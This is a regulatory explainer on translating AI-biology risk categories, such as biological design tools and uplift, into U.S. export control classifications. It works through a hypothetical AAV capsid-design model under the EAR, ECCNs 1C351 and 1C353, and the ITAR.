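# Translating AI-biology risk categories into U.S. Export Control Classification Numbers

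## How the U.S. control list works and why people try to map AI-biology risks onto it

The United States restricts exports of goods, software and technical information that have both civilian and weapons uses, and the restrictions can apply to AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A laboratory that has trained a protein-design model and wants to send it to a partner institute abroad has to find out whether it needs a licence. That depends largely on whether the model matches an entry on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of specifically controlled goods, software and technology. Each entry has a five-character code, its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

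Biosecurity researchers would describe the same model differently, because they sort AI tools by what the tools help a user do, such as designing a protein or predicting how a virus will behave. The Commerce Control List has no headings of that kind, so someone has to translate the researchers' categories into the list's. This works for some tools but not others because of how the list is built.

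Before looking for a code, the laboratory has to determine whether the EAR apply to its model. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to every item in the United States, every U.S.-origin item wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain U.S. content or derive from U.S. technology. They do not apply to published information and software or to the results of fundamental research, as the EAR define those terms. This exclusion matters for biological AI because much of the field is open. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis of 57 leading tools in which 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools that the analysts classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. If a laboratory has already posted its whole model for anyone to download, the model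 may fall outside the EAR and need no classification.

Even if the model is subject to the EAR, it may not need a licence. Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry on the list are designated EAR99, and many of them can be exported without a licence. The main exceptions come from end-use controls, which require a licence because of what an item will be used for or who will receive it. BIS can also put an item it thinks worth controlling into a temporary series of codes (0A521, 0D521 and so on) while it decides whether to write a permanent entry.

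### Reading an ECCN

BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read a code such as 2E001. The first digit gives one of ten categories, numbered 0 to 9. The letter gives one of five product groups: A for equipment, B for test, inspection and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. The last three digits indicate the reason for control. The table shows 2E001 beside 1C351, a code from the part of the list covering pathogens and toxins.

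| Part of the code | 2E001 | 1C351 |
|---|---|---|
| First digit: category | 2, Materials Processing | 1, Materials, Chemicals, Microorganisms and Toxins |
| Letter: product group | E, Technology | C, Materials |
| Last three digits: reason for control | 001, in the national security range (000–099) | 351, in the chemical and biological range (300–399) |

Several reasons for control can apply to one entry, and BIS chooses the first digit after the letter according to the reason that ranks highest. An item that BIS controls for both national security and missile technology gets a 0, while an item that it controls for missile technology alone gets a 1. The 0 in 2E001 therefore does not mean that no biological reason also applies. Somebody who searches the list only for codes in the 300s can miss entries that matter to a biology laboratory. Two nines after the letter, as in 2B991, mean that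 the United States imposes the control without a matching commitment from other governments.

Each code has an entry with a heading, the licence requirements, the licence exceptions, and the list of items controlled. If the heading ends with the words "see List of Items Controlled", it is only a summary, and the entry covers exactly what is in the items paragraph, even if other items fit the heading. A term in double quotation marks is defined elsewhere in the EAR, but a term without them may be too, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online federal text of the list.

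### Commodity, software and technology

The product group depends on whether the item is software, technology or a commodity, the three kinds of item the EAR recognise. BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, in the version current in August 2026, defines each of them. Software is a collection of one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out or that someone can convert into a form a computer can carry out. Technology is information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. A commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology.

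A freezer or a vial is plainly a commodity, but a trained model is harder to classify. Its weights (the numbers it learned in training, which determine its outputs) are not obviously instructions or information about how to make another item. The definition of technology lists "models" alongside blueprints, diagrams and formulae as forms that technology can take. But information in these forms counts as technology only if it is necessary for a listed activity, such as producing an item. Information that fails this test is outside the EAR, with a narrow exception for the antiboycott rules.

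Three of the words in that definition are themselves defined terms. Development covers all stages before serial production, from design research to prototypes and pilot production. Production covers manufacture and the steps around it, including assembly, inspection and quality assurance. Use means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. An ECCN that names only some of those six activities covers only those.

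Under the General Technology Note, in BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes*, technology is controlled if it is "required" for developing, producing or using a listed item, and each category of the list sets the terms of that control. The technology stays controlled even if the recipient plans to use it for a less strictly controlled item.

"Required" has a much narrower meaning in the EAR than in ordinary English. It refers only to the portion of technology or software that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". BIS gives the example of a hypothetical product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or above. With production methods A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a version that runs at 399 MHz. Adding D and E raises the speed to 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though making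 the controlled product also takes A, B and C.

That example uses a numerical performance level, but many entries do not set one. Under a note to the definition, the controlled characteristic for those entries is whatever the words of the entry describe, in their dictionary sense unless a regulation defines them. The note gives the example of military aircraft, where the controlled characteristic is being specially designed for a military use. Any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for that use is therefore "required", however minor. The same reasoning applies to an entry that names a bacterium or a toxin. For a biological AI model, it is hard to identify which portion, if any, corresponds to D and E in the earlier example, because a model that has learned protein chemistry in general looks more like A, B and C.

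### From a classification to a licence

In the simplest case, exporting means sending an item out of the United States, whether by transferring a file electronically or shipping a hard drive. Reexporting means shipping or transmitting an item from one foreign country to another, so the partner institute takes on its own obligations if it passes the model along.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The EAR treat it as an export to that person's country, so a Boston laboratory that shows controlled technology to a visiting researcher from China has legally exported it to China. The rule does not cover lawful permanent residents or certain protected individuals. This exemption was already in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012), and it remained after the general revision in which BIS (2016)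 brought its definitions of export, release and foreign person closer to those in the State Department's arms regulations. A research group with international staff may have to consider whether it needs a licence months before anyone thinks of sending a model abroad.

Once the laboratory has an ECCN and a destination, it checks the Commerce Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and sixteen columns across the top. Each column is labelled with a reason for control and a number. CB Column 1, for instance, is the first of three columns for chemical and biological weapons. The licence requirements in an ECCN list the columns that apply. If there is an X where the country's row meets one of those columns, the export needs a licence unless an exception is available.

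BIS illustrates the process with an invented entry, 2A000. An exporter wants to ship Chad a $10,000 item that falls under paragraph .a. The national security and anti-terrorism controls apply to the whole entry, but the nuclear control applies only to paragraph .b, so the exporter can ignore it. Chad's row has an X under NS Column 2 and none under AT Column 1. One X is enough to require a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments is capped at $5,000 for this entry, so it is not available. Another exception, GBS, is open to items in the entry, so the exporter then reads its conditions.

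The same item can therefore need a licence for one partner and none for another. China's row in the chart has more than ten marks, while Australia's has one. That mark is under CB Column 1, so a biology laboratory may need a licence even to export to a close ally. Some ECCNs state their licence requirement in full instead of using the chart, or refer the reader to another part of the EAR. Even where a cell is empty, the exporter must still check the EAR's general prohibitions, including those on certain recipients and end uses.

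### Two kinds of AI tool, and what uplift means

The U.S. control list does not use the vocabulary of AI risk. Much of that vocabulary goes back to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), which distinguished large language models from what it named biological design tools. Large language models train on large amounts of text, including scientific papers, and can answer questions, plan experiments or help users work out why an experiment failed. Biological design tools train on biological data and predict or design sequences, structures or functions. One of Sandbrink's examples is RFdiffusion, which generates new protein structures.

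He expected language models mainly to widen access, by letting more people do what trained specialists can already do, and design tools mainly to raise the ceiling of harm, by letting specialists make things that nobody could make before. He called these risks largely speculative at the time. He also expected the two kinds of tool to converge, and to some extent they have. Chan and colleagues cite work in which Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, designed protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) on its own, which laboratory tests then confirmed. The label "language model" or "design tool" is therefore not enough for an exporter to classify a tool.

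The other central term is uplift, which is how much more a user can do with an AI tool than without it. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, and the results so far depend heavily on the task. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though it led to modest gains in intermediate steps. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result may understate what current ones can do. In a 2026 study of entirely computer-based tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

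Uplift also varies with the user. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a complete novice, because that person can ask better questions and judge the answers, while a specialist mostly gains speed and breadth. A state programme may gain little relative to its already high baseline, but that gain could matter more in absolute terms. Uplift therefore depends on the tool, the user and the task, whereas an ECCN is assigned to the item and does not change with the user.

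### Who wants the mapping, and where it gets difficult

Laboratories want a mapping from risk categories to ECCNs because they often already have a risk assessment. A developer that has tested its model's ability to predict immune escape, for example, would like to know whether a worrying score changes what it may send to a partner. A mistake could lead it to export a controlled item without a required licence, which is a violation, or to spend time applying for a licence it doesn't need. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a 2026 brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an April 2026 survey in which exporters reported longer delays and less transparency at BIS.

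Compliance staff at universities and companies have to assign a code to the transaction and be able to defend it. They can ask BIS for a classification, though BIS warns that its answer is not a ruling that the item is subject to the EAR. An accurate ready-made table would save them work. However, in its work on automating classification with language models, IAPS says that no errors are acceptable and that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one. The same objection applies to a table that a compliance officer has to verify line by line.

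Policy makers instead use a mapping to see which AI capabilities existing entries already cover and which they don't, before deciding whether to write a new entry. Chan and colleagues find that developers and policy makers have yet to agree on which model capabilities create the greatest risks.

The difficulty for all of them is that risk categories describe functions, while list entries mostly describe named things and measured parameters. ECCN 2A226 covers valves with a nominal size of 5 mm or more, a bellows seal, and a body made of or lined with certain metals, among them alloys with more than 60% nickel. An engineer can check each of those against a data sheet. Chan and colleagues' review ranks capabilities, from predicting a structure through optimising an existing sequence, designing a working protein and generating a whole genome to producing an organism with hazardous properties.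 These levels are technically distinct, but none has a figure that an exporter could look up.

IAPS saw something similar when it tried a few classification questions on the language model Claude Opus 4.8. The model did well overall, but in one answer it relied on a match between the parameters in the item's description and the thresholds of a particular ECCN. The test was small and informal, but it illustrates how much of ordinary classification consists of matching parameters to thresholds, which a description of a protein-design model does not allow.

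Controlling items by name rather than by measurement creates a problem in biology. Most biological ECCNs come from the Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological weapons items. Sandbrink points out that the group's list is organised by taxonomy (which organism an agent is), and that design tools will probably make it easier to create harmful agents resembling no known pathogen or toxin. Such agents would have no obvious place on a list of names.

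The EAR do take function into account. Many entries cover parts or equipment "specially designed" for some purpose, and the test for that phrase, like the test for "required", depends on what an item's properties are peculiarly responsible for. The test is strict. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends an electrical signal and so could in principle set off an explosive charge. It is not "specially designed" for that purpose, because its short range and simple encoding are not the properties that a detonating device needs. A biosecurity researcher, who asks what a tool could help someone do, might well count the opener as a concern, but it does not match the EAR entry for detonating equipment. Many biological AI tools are in the same position with respect to the entries on pathogens.

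The translation therefore must follow a fixed order. The laboratory first describes its tool in the EAR's own terms, separating weights, code, data and outputs, since each may need its own classification. It then compares each piece with the entries for pathogens, toxins and genetic elements, with those for laboratory equipment and the related software and technology (including 2E001), and with ECCN 4E091, which covers model weights and comes off the list on 19 November 2026. If nothing matches, the rules on end uses and recipients still apply. It makes sense to record the results in a mapping table and test the table against known cases only after these steps.

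## Describing an AI-biology tool in terms the regulations recognise

Suppose the laboratory is in Boston and works on gene therapy. It has trained a protein model to design capsids, the protein shells that carry a therapeutic gene into a patient's cells. The designs start from the capsid of adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus that many gene therapies use as a carrier. The laboratory trained the 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, most of them single amino acids. It has kept the model closed but plans to send copies to a hospital in Germany and a research institute in China. One employee who uses the model in Boston is a Chinese national without U.S. permanent residence. Each of these facts can affect the classification or the need for a licence.

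The laboratory's biosecurity staff would probably start from a published risk taxonomy. The answer they get depends on which one they choose.

### How the risk taxonomies assign a level

The analysis of 57 leading tools that Chan and colleagues cite is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. The index sorts tools by function. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, lists its eight categories:

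1. Viral vector design
2. Protein engineering
3. Small biomolecule design
4. Genetic modification and genome design
5. Pathogen property prediction
6. Immune system modeling and vaccine design
7. Host–pathogen interaction prediction
8. Experimental design, simulation and automation

The assessors found 1,131 tools according to Zakaria, or 1,107 according to Chan and colleagues, and narrowed them to 57 at the frontier of their fields. They scored each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the two scores to determine how urgently the tool needed action. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as Red, meaning high concern, and 15 as Amber, meaning that they need a case-by-case follow-up. Zakaria reports that action was recommended for 23% of the tools, should be considered for 26%, and was not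 immediately required for 51%. Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

The capsid model could go under "Viral vector design" because of its purpose or "Protein engineering" because of its method. Zakaria warns that rigid categories miss cases at the boundaries, and this is one of them. The choice could affect how closely anyone looks at the tool, since protein engineering had the most tools needing immediate action, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, an April 2026 hackathon paper by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues. They also point out that the index does not name its 57 finalists, which they take to be a deliberate precaution against misuse. A developer therefore cannot look up its own tool. RAND is planning a calculator that would give developers a self-assessment of risk from the model characteristics and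 deployment choices they enter, but says the result will not serve as a safety certificate.

Chan and colleagues' own taxonomy has ten capabilities, each with a risk tier. Four are High:

- gene editing applied to pathogens
- rewriting a gene sequence so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles the original
- altering a protein's function
- running automated laboratory experiments

Tools that predict biosecurity risk are Moderate–High, because a user could instead use them to search for hazardous designs. Protein design, genetic circuit design and drug screening are Moderate. Data analysis and library screening are Low.

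The tiers reflect capability, accessibility and possible consequences, and the review offers them as a heuristic, without a validated scoring system. A tool's tier also depends on context. Protein design is Moderate in isolation, but its tier rises when the user can also order synthetic DNA, works inside a trusted institution, or lets an AI agent run the experiments. The capsid model would start at Moderate, but a cautious assessor might raise it to High because the laboratory can have its designs synthesised and because redesigning a capsid can change what the protein does.

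Developers of general-purpose models use thresholds instead of functional categories. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes two catastrophic outcomes that Meta's framework defines for chemical and biological risk. CB1 is the spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and CB2 is the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. Meta tested Code World Model, an open model for programming, on public questions and two private sets. One private set covered dual-use skills, and the other covered workflows that lead directly to harmful agents or to harmless stand-ins for them. The model consistently scored no higher than comparable open models such as Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of either outcome.

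The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI tied their thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 level required stronger internal security against model theft and deployment limits aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. OpenAI's "High capability" level called for tighter security and protections against misuse before outside release. In the companies' 2025 policies, the biological part of both levels covered models that could substantially help people with only basic technical training. Neither level has any legal effect on a model's ECCN, but a company that guards its weights against theft is also keeping them unpublished, which matters under the EAR.

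### What a classifier needs to know as well

An export classifier needs several facts that a risk assessor can do without. The classifier must know which organisms and toxins the tool deals with, because the biological entries list specific ones. "Pathogen property prediction" could cover both a model of a listed virus and a model of an unlisted plant disease. The classifier must also know how much computation went into training, because ECCN 4E091 uses that amount as its threshold. The laboratory can estimate it from the numbers of parameters and tokens. Finally, the classifier needs to know where the developer made the item, since a U.S.-origin item remains subject to the EAR wherever it goes, and whether each file is already public.

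The licence decision then depends on the destination, the recipient, the recipient's intended use, and the nationality of anyone in the United States who will see controlled information. The index's maturity and availability score comes closest to one of these facts, but it is a single score for the whole tool, and a developer may have published the code but withheld the weights.

Some of what the taxonomies record does not affect the ECCN. For example, Meta's conclusion about Code World Model depended on how other open models performed, so a stronger open model could change that conclusion without changing the ECCN of Code World Model's weights.

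The laboratory should still keep the risk assessment with its export file. Several EAR provisions, including those on weapons end uses, depend on what an exporter knows, and a test report showing that the model can do something dangerous is evidence of knowledge. An exporter with such a report will find it hard to argue later that it had no reason to ask what the recipient wanted the model for.

### Splitting the tool into items

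Risk assessors usually score a tool as a single item, but the laboratory sends abroad a bundle of files, often with advice. The table divides the capsid model into eight parts that may need separate treatment.

| Part | How it is likely to fit the EAR's terms | What the laboratory should record |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Software or technology; unsettled | Parameters, training tokens, who holds copies |
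| Source code for training and running the model | Software | What each program does and whether it is public |
| Training data | Technology, if necessary for developing, producing or using an item | Organisms covered; public and unpublished portions |
| Generated sequences | Technology, on the same condition | The organism or toxin each one comes from or resembles |
| Laboratory protocols | Technology, on the same condition | The organism, the equipment and the steps covered |
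| Documentation | Technology, on the same condition | Whether it explains operation only or also how to build the model |
| Hosted access | A service, through which software or technology may pass | What a remote user can see, run and download |
| Human help | An activity, in which somebody may release technology | Who advises whom, and about what |

Generated sequences are easy to misclassify because the same design can exist in two forms. A capsid sequence in a text file is information, but the DNA a supplier makes from it is a material, which the laboratory must compare with the entries for genetic elements. Whether either form matches an entry depends mostly on the organism.

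Protocols and test results are easy to overlook because people may not think of them as part of the model. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) shows how much controlled information a safety evaluation can produce. The EAR cover proprietary information about how to produce pathogens such as Nipah virus or the 1918 influenza strain, and toxins such as ricin. When evaluators test whether a model can help with such work, their prompts, the model's answers and their reports may all contain that information. If a tester in Washington sends the results to a British colleague in Palo Alto, the message may count as an export to the United Kingdom under the EAR.

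OpenAI raised this problem with the White House in October 2025. It listed export controls among the obstacles to safety testing and asked for general authorisations so that companies would not need a separate licence for each test. A model for designing AAV capsids is less likely to produce this kind of information than a chatbot that answers questions about ricin. But if the Boston laboratory runs a safety evaluation that includes listed pathogens, the evaluation report needs its own record, and the report could be more tightly controlled than the model.

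Human help is the hardest part to describe. A scientist who explains over a video call how to produce a controlled virus has released technology, even without sending a file. The EAR also restrict what U.S. persons anywhere in the world may do to support biological weapons. This restriction covers services that a person knows "may assist or benefit" such weapons, and Bloomfield and colleagues worry that the wording could deter researchers from testing models at all. They think good-faith testing should fall outside the restriction, but BIS had not said so when they wrote. Hosted access raises a related difficulty, because a remote user can obtain a model's outputs without receiving its weights.

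Splitting a tool this way can hide a risk that comes from combining its parts. Chan and colleagues describe how "agentic scaffolding", software that lets a model plan and call on other tools, can make a system more capable than the model alone. In one set of tests they cite, scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high model directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequence. An assessor would give the model, the scaffolding and the robot driver a higher tier in combination than separately, but an export classifier may examine each one and find that none matches an entry.

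### Are model weights software or technology?

The weights are usually the most valuable part of the tool and the hardest to classify. To count as software, they would have to be instructions for a computer. The capsid model's weights are 10 billion numbers that do nothing on their own. A separate program multiplies them with a numerical version of the input sequence to produce a prediction. On this view, the program is the software and the weights are data it uses.

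There is also a reasonable argument for treating the weights as part of the program. The code that runs the model may be short and generic, and it would produce nonsense if random numbers replaced the trained weights. Nearly everything that distinguishes a capsid designer from any other protein model of the same architecture is in the weights. Some file formats also store the weights with a description of the calculations to be performed, which makes the file closer to a program. The laboratory should therefore record the format of the file it sends as well as the contents.

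"Technology" does not fit much better. The usual examples, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, are things an engineer can read, but nobody can read weights in that way. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, partly because people do not discuss weights parameter by parameter or use them to express ideas. This free-speech argument does not bind anyone interpreting the EAR, but it points to the same difficulty with treating weights as "technology".

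Whether the weights meet the definition of technology also depends on which item they are necessary for, and this is unclear. They are necessary for operating the model, but if the model consists mainly of its weights, this means only that the weights are necessary for themselves. They are not strictly necessary for making an AAV capsid, because laboratories were engineering capsids before these models existed. Someone classifying the weights could reasonably say that they contain information for developing improved capsids. Even then, the weights would be controlled technology only if the capsid or some other item they help to make were on the list, and if they met the much narrower test of being "required" for that item.

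BIS treated the weights of one class of AI model as technology when it wrote an entry for them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the agency's January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, using the new ECCN 4E091, in which the letter E stands for technology. The entry applies to closed-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. The choice suggests how BIS would classify smaller models but doesn't settle it, because BIS can put an item in any product group when it writes an entry, and the new entry didn't change any general definition.

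Manlangit and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that the Commerce Control List does not clearly designate model weights or general protein-design software as controlled. That was too broad a claim about weights in general, because 4E091 was still on the list, but it fairly describes most protein models, which no entry mentions by name. The hackathon team says its reading of the law was not independently checked, so a compliance officer should not rely on it alone.

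Whether the weights count as technology or software matters for the Boston employee, because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code, and trained weights do not look much like source code. Letting a Chinese national open the files could amount to an export to China if the weights are controlled technology, but would fall outside the rule if they are software in a form other than source code. The distinction does not matter if the weights match no entry and no end-use control applies, but the laboratory cannot know that at this stage. It is safer to look for a match in both product groups, D and E, and to assume the weights are technology when deciding staff access.

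### Published information and open release

The laboratory should check the exclusions before searching the list for an ECCN. Section 734.7 of the EAR covers published technology and software, which must be available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example through a public library, an open conference or a website that anyone can visit. Because the exclusion applies to both, it doesn't matter here whether weights count as software or technology. If a developer posts a complete set of weights for anyone to download and pass on, those weights are published.

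It is less certain whether the exclusion covers intermediate forms of release. Chan and colleagues describe a range from fully open weights, to access for vetted researchers, to closed models available only through an interface. A developer that decides who may download a model has not made it available to the public, however many applications it approves. A licence that lets anyone download the file but forbids them to pass it on is a harder case, because the test covers further dissemination as well as initial access. A developer using such a licence would be wise to ask BIS before relying on the exclusion.

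Each part of the tool has to qualify as published separately. The Boston laboratory's published paper on the model's architecture and results is outside the EAR, but the weights, the code and the unpublished measurements in the training data are still subject to it. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a model trained entirely on public data can still produce unpublished information, because its answers may combine facts in ways that no single source does. Confidential test results would not usually qualify as published either, even if every test question came from a textbook.

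Modifying an open model has a similar effect. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers trained it further on data from 110 harmful human viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify SARS-CoV-2 variants that escape immunity. If a laboratory did the same and did not publish the new weights, they would be subject to the EAR, although the original published weights would still not be.

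The share of tools that the exclusion removes from the EAR depends on what counts as open. The Global Risk Index found that 82.5% of its finalists had at least one open-source component, but that component might be the code while the weights stay closed, so the figure is a poor guide to how many tools are excluded. The figure for Red tools is more useful because it counts only fully open tools, which make up 8 of the 13. If those eight also meet the legal test, a majority of the tools that most worried the assessors are outside the EAR. But 13 tools is a small set, and an assessor's "fully open source" may not match the wording of section 734.7.

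The index and the EAR therefore treat openness in opposite ways. Wide availability is one factor in the index's rating of how much concern a tool deserves, whereas complete availability takes a tool out of the EAR. Chan and colleagues report that the index's analysts found no correlation between misuse-relevant capabilities and accessibility, so the most capable tools are not reliably the most closed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), access to Google DeepMind's protein designer AlphaProteo is restricted to selected researchers, while another tool, ConoDL, is available with open weights. The report also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

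A developer cannot undo an open release. Chan and colleagues point out that monitoring, revoking access and screening outputs all depend on the developer still controlling the deployment. Similarly, BIS cannot usefully require a licence for a file that anyone can download. However, the restrictions on U.S. persons' support for biological weapons still apply to someone working with an open model.

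### Fundamental research

Universities rely more on section 734.8, which covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. If a project meets these conditions, its results can be outside the EAR even before publication, so a doctoral student from China can discuss unpublished findings with colleagues at an American university without anyone checking an ECCN.

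The exclusion covers results that researchers intend to share, so it does not cover the capsid model's weights, which the laboratory has decided to keep closed, even though the same project produced a published paper. If a university group planned to release its weights but then agreed with a company to keep them confidential, the weights would be subject to the EAR from the time of that decision. Researchers do not normally lose the exclusion when a sponsor briefly reviews a paper to check that it does not disclose the sponsor's own secrets or spoil a patent application.

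Using an input in fundamental research does not exclude that input from the EAR. If a company lends a university its unpublished production protocol for a listed virus, the protocol remains controlled even if the research results are not subject to the EAR. In an AI project, the borrowed input could be an unpublished dataset or another developer's closed model.

### When the State Department's rules apply

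Some biological items fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers and which cover military items. An item controlled under the ITAR is generally not subject to the EAR, so the laboratory should check the ITAR before it looks for an ECCN. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the biological part of the ITAR covers agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes and the related "technical data", the counterpart to "technology" in the EAR. Almost any export of such data to a foreign person needs authorisation, and the exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia do not cover information about biological agents.

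The relevant part of the ITAR's control list is Category XIV. One of its paragraphs covers genetically modified agents that meet two conditions. The agent must be on a short list of dangerous organisms and toxins, which includes the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and smallpox virus. It must also have modifications that are known or reasonably expected to make it persist longer in the environment or help it overcome detection, protective equipment, immunity or medical treatment. Other paragraphs cover agents formulated for dissemination as weapons.

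Requiring both conditions matters for gene therapy. Many patients already have antibodies against natural AAV, so capsid designers often look for variants that those antibodies do not recognise. Such a capsid overcomes natural immunity in Category XIV's terms, but it does not meet this paragraph because AAV is not one of the named organisms. The same design goal applied to smallpox virus would meet both conditions. A risk taxonomy that flags "immune evasion" without recording the organism would not distinguish the two cases.

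The model's weights would come under the ITAR only if they were technical data for a military item or the laboratory had built them for one. A general model of AAV capsids is far from meeting either condition. A version trained further on a Category XIV organism to predict which changes defeat a vaccine would be much closer, and the laboratory should take legal advice before showing it to any foreign colleague. If it is unclear whether the ITAR applies, the laboratory can ask the State Department to decide through a commodity jurisdiction request.

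### The record for the capsid model

The laboratory can now write down what it knows in a form a classifier can use. Each item needs its own record, and this one is for the weights.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Trained weights of a protein model |
| Function | Designs AAV capsids for gene therapy |
| Size and training | 10 billion parameters; 1 trillion tokens |
| Origin | Developed and trained in Boston |
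| Kind of item | Software or technology, unsettled; check groups D and E |
| Organisms and toxins | Designs based on AAV; the general protein data used in training also include pathogen proteins |
| Public status | Paper published; weights and code unpublished |
| Fundamental research | Exclusion not available, because the laboratory keeps the weights closed |
| ITAR | No Category XIV organism among the design targets; no military purpose |
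| Foreign recipients | A hospital in Germany and a research institute in China; ownership and other work still to be checked |
| Access in the United States | One employee is a Chinese national without permanent residence, who runs the model and can open the weight files |
| Stated end use | Gene-therapy research |
| Separate records needed | Running code, manual, unpublished training data, designed sequences, production protocol, remote support |
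| Risk assessment | "Viral vector design" or "Protein engineering" in the Global Risk Index; Moderate in Chan and colleagues' tiers, possibly High with synthesis access |
| Transfer date | Not fixed; ECCN 4E091 leaves the list on 19 November 2026 |

On these facts, the weights are subject to the EAR. The laboratory is most likely to get the entry on organisms wrong, because its scientists think of the model as an AAV tool and may not know what else was in the protein data. They should find out before anyone compares the model with the pathogen entries. If they later train it on another virus, they should start a new record, even if the architecture and file size stay the same.

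## Pathogens, toxins and genetic elements: ECCNs 1C351, 1C353 and 1E001

The capsid model's record lists one virus, AAV, and states that the general training data also include pathogen proteins. The laboratory next compares each part of the tool with five entries in Category 1 of the Commerce Control List, three covering materials and two covering information about them.

| ECCN | Subject | What decides a match |
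|---|---|---|
| 1C351 | Human and animal pathogens and toxins | The agent's name |
| 1C353 | Genetic elements and genetically modified organisms | A gene specific to a listed agent, or one that codes for a listed toxin |
| 1C354 | Plant pathogens | The agent's name |
| 1E001 | Technology for most Category 1 materials, including those above | Whether it is required for "development" or "production" |
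| 1E351 | Technology for the same biological materials and some chemicals | Whether it is for disposal |

### The named agents

In the eCFR text of 12 August 2026, ECCN 1C351 lists 58 viruses or groups of viruses from the Australia Group's list and one more that the United States regulates domestically as a "select agent". It also lists 22 kinds of bacteria, 22 toxins or groups of toxins, and two fungi. ECCN 1C354 lists 20 plant pathogens, most of them fungi. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that removes ECCN 4E091 on 19 November, amends the same part of the EAR, but its summary mentions no biological entry.

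The pathogen names in ECCN 1C351 differ in breadth. "Ebolavirus" covers every member of the genus, whereas two subtypes of tick-borne encephalitis virus each have their own paragraph. A developer who describes a model as covering "coronaviruses" has to say which ones, because MERS-related and SARS-related coronaviruses are listed and common-cold coronaviruses are not.

ECCN 1C351 covers pathogens as isolated live cultures, including dormant or dried ones, and toxins as preparations isolated or extracted from any source. It applies regardless of quantity or attenuation, so a weakened strain that the domestic select-agent rules exempt can still need an export licence. Vaccines are covered separately, under 1C991. Cultures fall under 1C351 whether the agent is "natural, enhanced or modified", so a modified Nipah virus is still Nipah virus for export purposes, whether a scientist or an AI tool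 chose the modifications.

### Genes and modified organisms

ECCN 1C353 covers any genetically modified organism that contains, and any genetic element that codes for, one of the following:

- a gene or translated product (in practice, a protein) specific to a listed virus
- a gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus, if it also meets one of two tests of harmfulness
- a listed toxin or one of its subunits

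A gene from a listed virus does not have to be harmful to fall under 1C353, which can surprise gene-therapy laboratories. For example, laboratories routinely use the gene for the surface protein of vesicular stomatitis virus, a listed virus that mainly affects livestock, in other viral vectors. A plasmid (a small ring of DNA) with that gene appears to match 1C353 even though it cannot cause the disease. The entry covers genes "specific to" a listed virus but does not define the phrase, so it is harder to tell whether it covers a gene that a harmless relative shares almost unchanged.

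The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added the words about translated products to the clause on viruses, effective 17 January 2023. UCCS's *Genetic Elements & Genetically-modified Organisms*, a university compliance page last updated six days earlier, gives the old wording, which mentions only genes. The difference matters for AI-designed DNA because a tool can rewrite a gene so that its DNA looks unfamiliar but still codes for the same protein. Someone comparing only the DNA could miss the match, but the current wording covers an element that codes for a listed virus's protein, whatever its DNA sequence.

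### Which destinations need a licence

All five entries carry chemical and biological (CB) controls and anti-terrorism controls. The biological items and their technology used to fall under CB Column 1 of the Country Chart, which meant a licence for every destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) moved nearly all of them to CB Column 2 on 8 December 2023. Column 2 requires a licence for all destinations outside the Australia Group, such as China, but not for members such as Germany.

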